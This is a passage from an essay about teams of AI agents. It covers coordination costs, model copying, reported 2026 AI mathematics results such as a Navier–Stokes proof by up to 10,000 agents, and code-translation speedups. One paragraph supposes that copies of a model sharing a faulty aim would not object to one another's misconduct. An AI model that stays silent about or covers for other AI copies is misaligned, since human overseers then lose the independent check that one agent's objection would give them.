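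*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends judging a team of agents much as economists judge a firm, by whether one more member contributes more than it consumes. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports how much text teams of agents used while developing applications. As the teams grew, the amount used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose, while the total rose throughout.

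The pair-counting model shows how much of that text may have gone on coordination. Suppose a job takes *W* tokens of real work, a token being a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, and each agent spends *c* tokens on each colleague. Each of *n* agents then uses

*W*/*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)

tokens, which is lowest when *n* = √(*W*/*c*). If the lowest point is at eight agents, *c* is *W*/64, and the team spends nearly half its tokens on coordination. Sixteen agents would spend almost four times as much on coordination as on the job. By this measure, one agent is always the cheapest choice, and people would use eight only to finish sooner or get a better result.

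### What copying removes

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that people pay too much attention to how clever each AI system will be and too little to what large numbers of them could do together. In an essay about fully automated firms, which he later adapted as the animated video *What will automated firms look like?*, Patel attributed these collective advantages to AI being digital. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes his list of what can happen to AI workers, who can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed". (To distill a model is to train another, usually smaller, model to reproduce what it does.)

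Copying a model removes most of the cost of hiring and training. A human institute that wants a thousand more specialists must train each one for years, whereas a developer trains one model and every copy has the same knowledge. The workforce therefore has to overcome the burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones described only once, instead of again for each new member. Copies still have to learn about the project, much as Ought's relay players did, but they can read the notes far faster.

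Copies also have no private career interests, so they have no reason to seek a bigger department or hide bad news to protect a promotion. An automated firm could therefore avoid some of the trouble that managers had with prediction markets. This helps only if the copies' shared aims match the firm's. A fault in one copy's aims is probably present in all of them, so the firm could not rely on other copies to object, as a human organization can when one employee is dishonest.

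But copying doesn't make serial work parallel. In Minecraft, agents still need the recipe for the wall before they can build it, however many of them are available. Copying also doesn't add new points of view. Two copies with the same information tend to overlook the same things, so averaging their judgments or taking the best of their attempts helps less.

Combining different models in a team has not yet helped much. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models, debating teams scored about two percentage points higher than teams of the strong model alone, but teams with a coordinator scored nearly 13 points lower. These mixtures mainly varied ability. Teams of models trained on different material might gain more.

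Combining results is also still a burden for AI teams. A single agent has access to its whole history, while team members have to compress their findings into messages. Patel's list includes merging, which would let a firm combine what many copies had learned into one mind. No human organization can do this, and it could largely overcome the one-mind problem. Kim and colleagues' agents exchanged only text, so the experiments don't test merging.

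### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Much larger groups of agents have worked on mathematics. One of them produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, which settled a question open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The question was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, and either a proof that it does or a single counterexample would answer it.

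The agents found such a case. According to TVP World, the fluid starts out smooth and a smooth outside force acts on it, but the solution breaks down after a finite time. Smithsonian Magazine describes the flow as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. Agents then wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI's mathematicians directed as many as 10,000 agents in solving a Millennium Prize problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Programmer Simon Willison, quoting OpenAI's description on his blog, reports that the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to produce the Lean version. He also reports that they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios'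 *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The agents worked mostly on their own. On average, each sent about three messages an hour, and the group wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message. If each message went to one recipient, at most about 5% of the possible pairs of agents were ever in contact.

People also did some of the coordinating. OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas between groups of agents that were following different lines of reasoning, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The agents also exchanged findings directly and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to consolidate promising ideas (MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours*). So even a network of copies needed someone to notice which ideas belonged together, as Krush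 did for the World's chess team.

One agent writing at the same average speed would have needed a hundred years to produce 130 billion tokens. Most of that text probably explored approaches that failed, so the proof itself need not have contained a hundred years of reasoning. No chain of steps in the search can have lasted longer than 88 hours, or about 13 million tokens at the average speed. Solving the problem therefore required far less serial work than its 90-year history might suggest, at least for minds that already knew everything mathematicians had written about it.

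People could also produce that much text. If 10,000 people talked at 150 words a minute, they would match it in a little over half a working year. An institute of that size could talk for much longer without solving the problem, however. It could not easily assemble 10,000 members who all know the relevant mathematics, switch approaches without reluctance and write notes that any colleague can follow at once.

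### One agent and one prompt

A month later, OpenAI published results on 372 more open problems. It used a single agent and a single prompt for almost all of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The average result took about three hours of computing, which they very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes search used at least 6,500 times as much text as the average result.

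An even cheaper set of results had appeared in August. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to solve ten long-standing problems would cost about $2,000 in total.

These results are evidence against the idea that organization can replace individual ability. OpenAI did not need to divide the work to solve most of these problems, because one sufficiently capable agent could do it alone. For Navier–Stokes, a large number of agents may have been essential, or may only have produced the answer sooner. OpenAI has not reported what one agent would have achieved with the same total computing power.

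The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. If every attempt on any problem had an independent 9% chance of success, ten copies working on each problem would have succeeded on about 62% of them. If instead the model could solve only 9% of the problems, however many times it tried, extra copies would have added nothing. The truth is probably in between. Running the same model repeatedly on the problems it failed would measure how far its copies share blind spots.

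### How the human research network compares

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in six months of 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. AI was not just finding counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

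At that pace, 64 of the problems would be solved in a year. From 1992 to 2025, the average was less than one a year, so progress became about 70 times as fast. To keep up, the human network would need about 70 times as many mathematicians if the returns exponent λ is 1, 290 times as many if it is 0.75, and 4,900 times as many if it is 0.5. If the world has 100,000 research mathematicians, that means 7 million, 29 million or 490 million people, all far beyond any realistic plan.

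This calculation is biased against human mathematicians, because famous open problems are ones they have already failed to solve. They also spend most of their time on other questions, on teaching and on explaining what they have found. The AI results may slow down once the systems have solved the problems within their reach. Some of the 32 were also joint achievements. For instance, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 by working with the company's Claude models. But the gap is so wide that none of these corrections is likely to close it.

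People also have to understand the results. In a 2026 talk reported by The Decoder, Terence Tao warned that mathematics could go from having too few proofs to having more than people can review. OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 papers. Different mathematicians can read different papers, but somebody has to understand several of them together before they can become part of a wider theory. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expected some uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas.

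### Faster code without faster progress

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. At the rates Brooks reported for IBM's programmers, the same number of lines would have taken one person between 54 and 357 years.

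Those programmers were designing new systems, however, and a translation is much easier to divide. The old program specifies exactly what each part of the new one must do, and engineers can run both to see whether they behave alike. The port is therefore strong evidence that AI can remove coordination costs from a large task whose structure people have already worked out, as earlier programmers had for Bun.

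Writing code faster may do little to speed up a whole research program. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

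About 88% of code changes at DeepMind still needed a person to steer them or contribute. If those changes took as long as before and the other 12% took no time, the work would go only about 14% faster, by Amdahl's formula. AI probably speeds up many of the supervised changes too. But researchers also have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish, and writing code faster does not shorten either.

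Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, gave a more optimistic account in an interview published in late November. The News International reported that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. An outsider can't easily tell whether the situation had changed within weeks or the two statements described different things.

### Human ideas and easy checking

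The AI results built on existing human mathematics, rather than coming from a separate civilization that outpaced ours. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding his favorite trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. Leech and colleagues describe another result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose main contribution was to make two existing methods compatible.

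This is what we would expect if insights depend on one mind knowing the relevant ideas. In the earlier example, the chance that a particular researcher knew all ten ingredients was one in 10 billion. For a model with a 90% chance of knowing each ingredient, it would be 35%. AI's success therefore suggests that human mathematicians had already published many of the ingredients for major theorems, but that no one person knew enough of them. It also gives some support to Evans and colleagues' view that no mind is really alone, since the models learned from what a whole society had written.

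A human institution could try to exploit the same opportunity by training people more broadly or paying them to look for connections between distant fields. It could also use narrow search tools, if its rules allowed them. Nobody knows how many of the 2026 results such an institution would have found, or how long it would have taken.

Even the choice of problem depended partly on people. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumors that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company acted after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied the allegations and said it had not seen their work. A rumor that a problem is solvable is useful in itself because it justifies spending millions of dollars on a search. The first Polymath project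 had the same advantage.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because Lean can check whether a proof is valid, regardless of who wrote it. TechSpot points out that developers use such pass-or-fail signals to train their models in mathematics and programming, and that the method is harder to apply where correctness is less clear-cut. Automatic checking also lowers coordination costs, because an agent can safely build on another agent's lemma once a computer has checked it.

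Medicine has no such checker. A thousand copies could propose treatments for a disease in an afternoon, and hospitals could test several treatments at once, but each trial would still last as long as patients take to respond.
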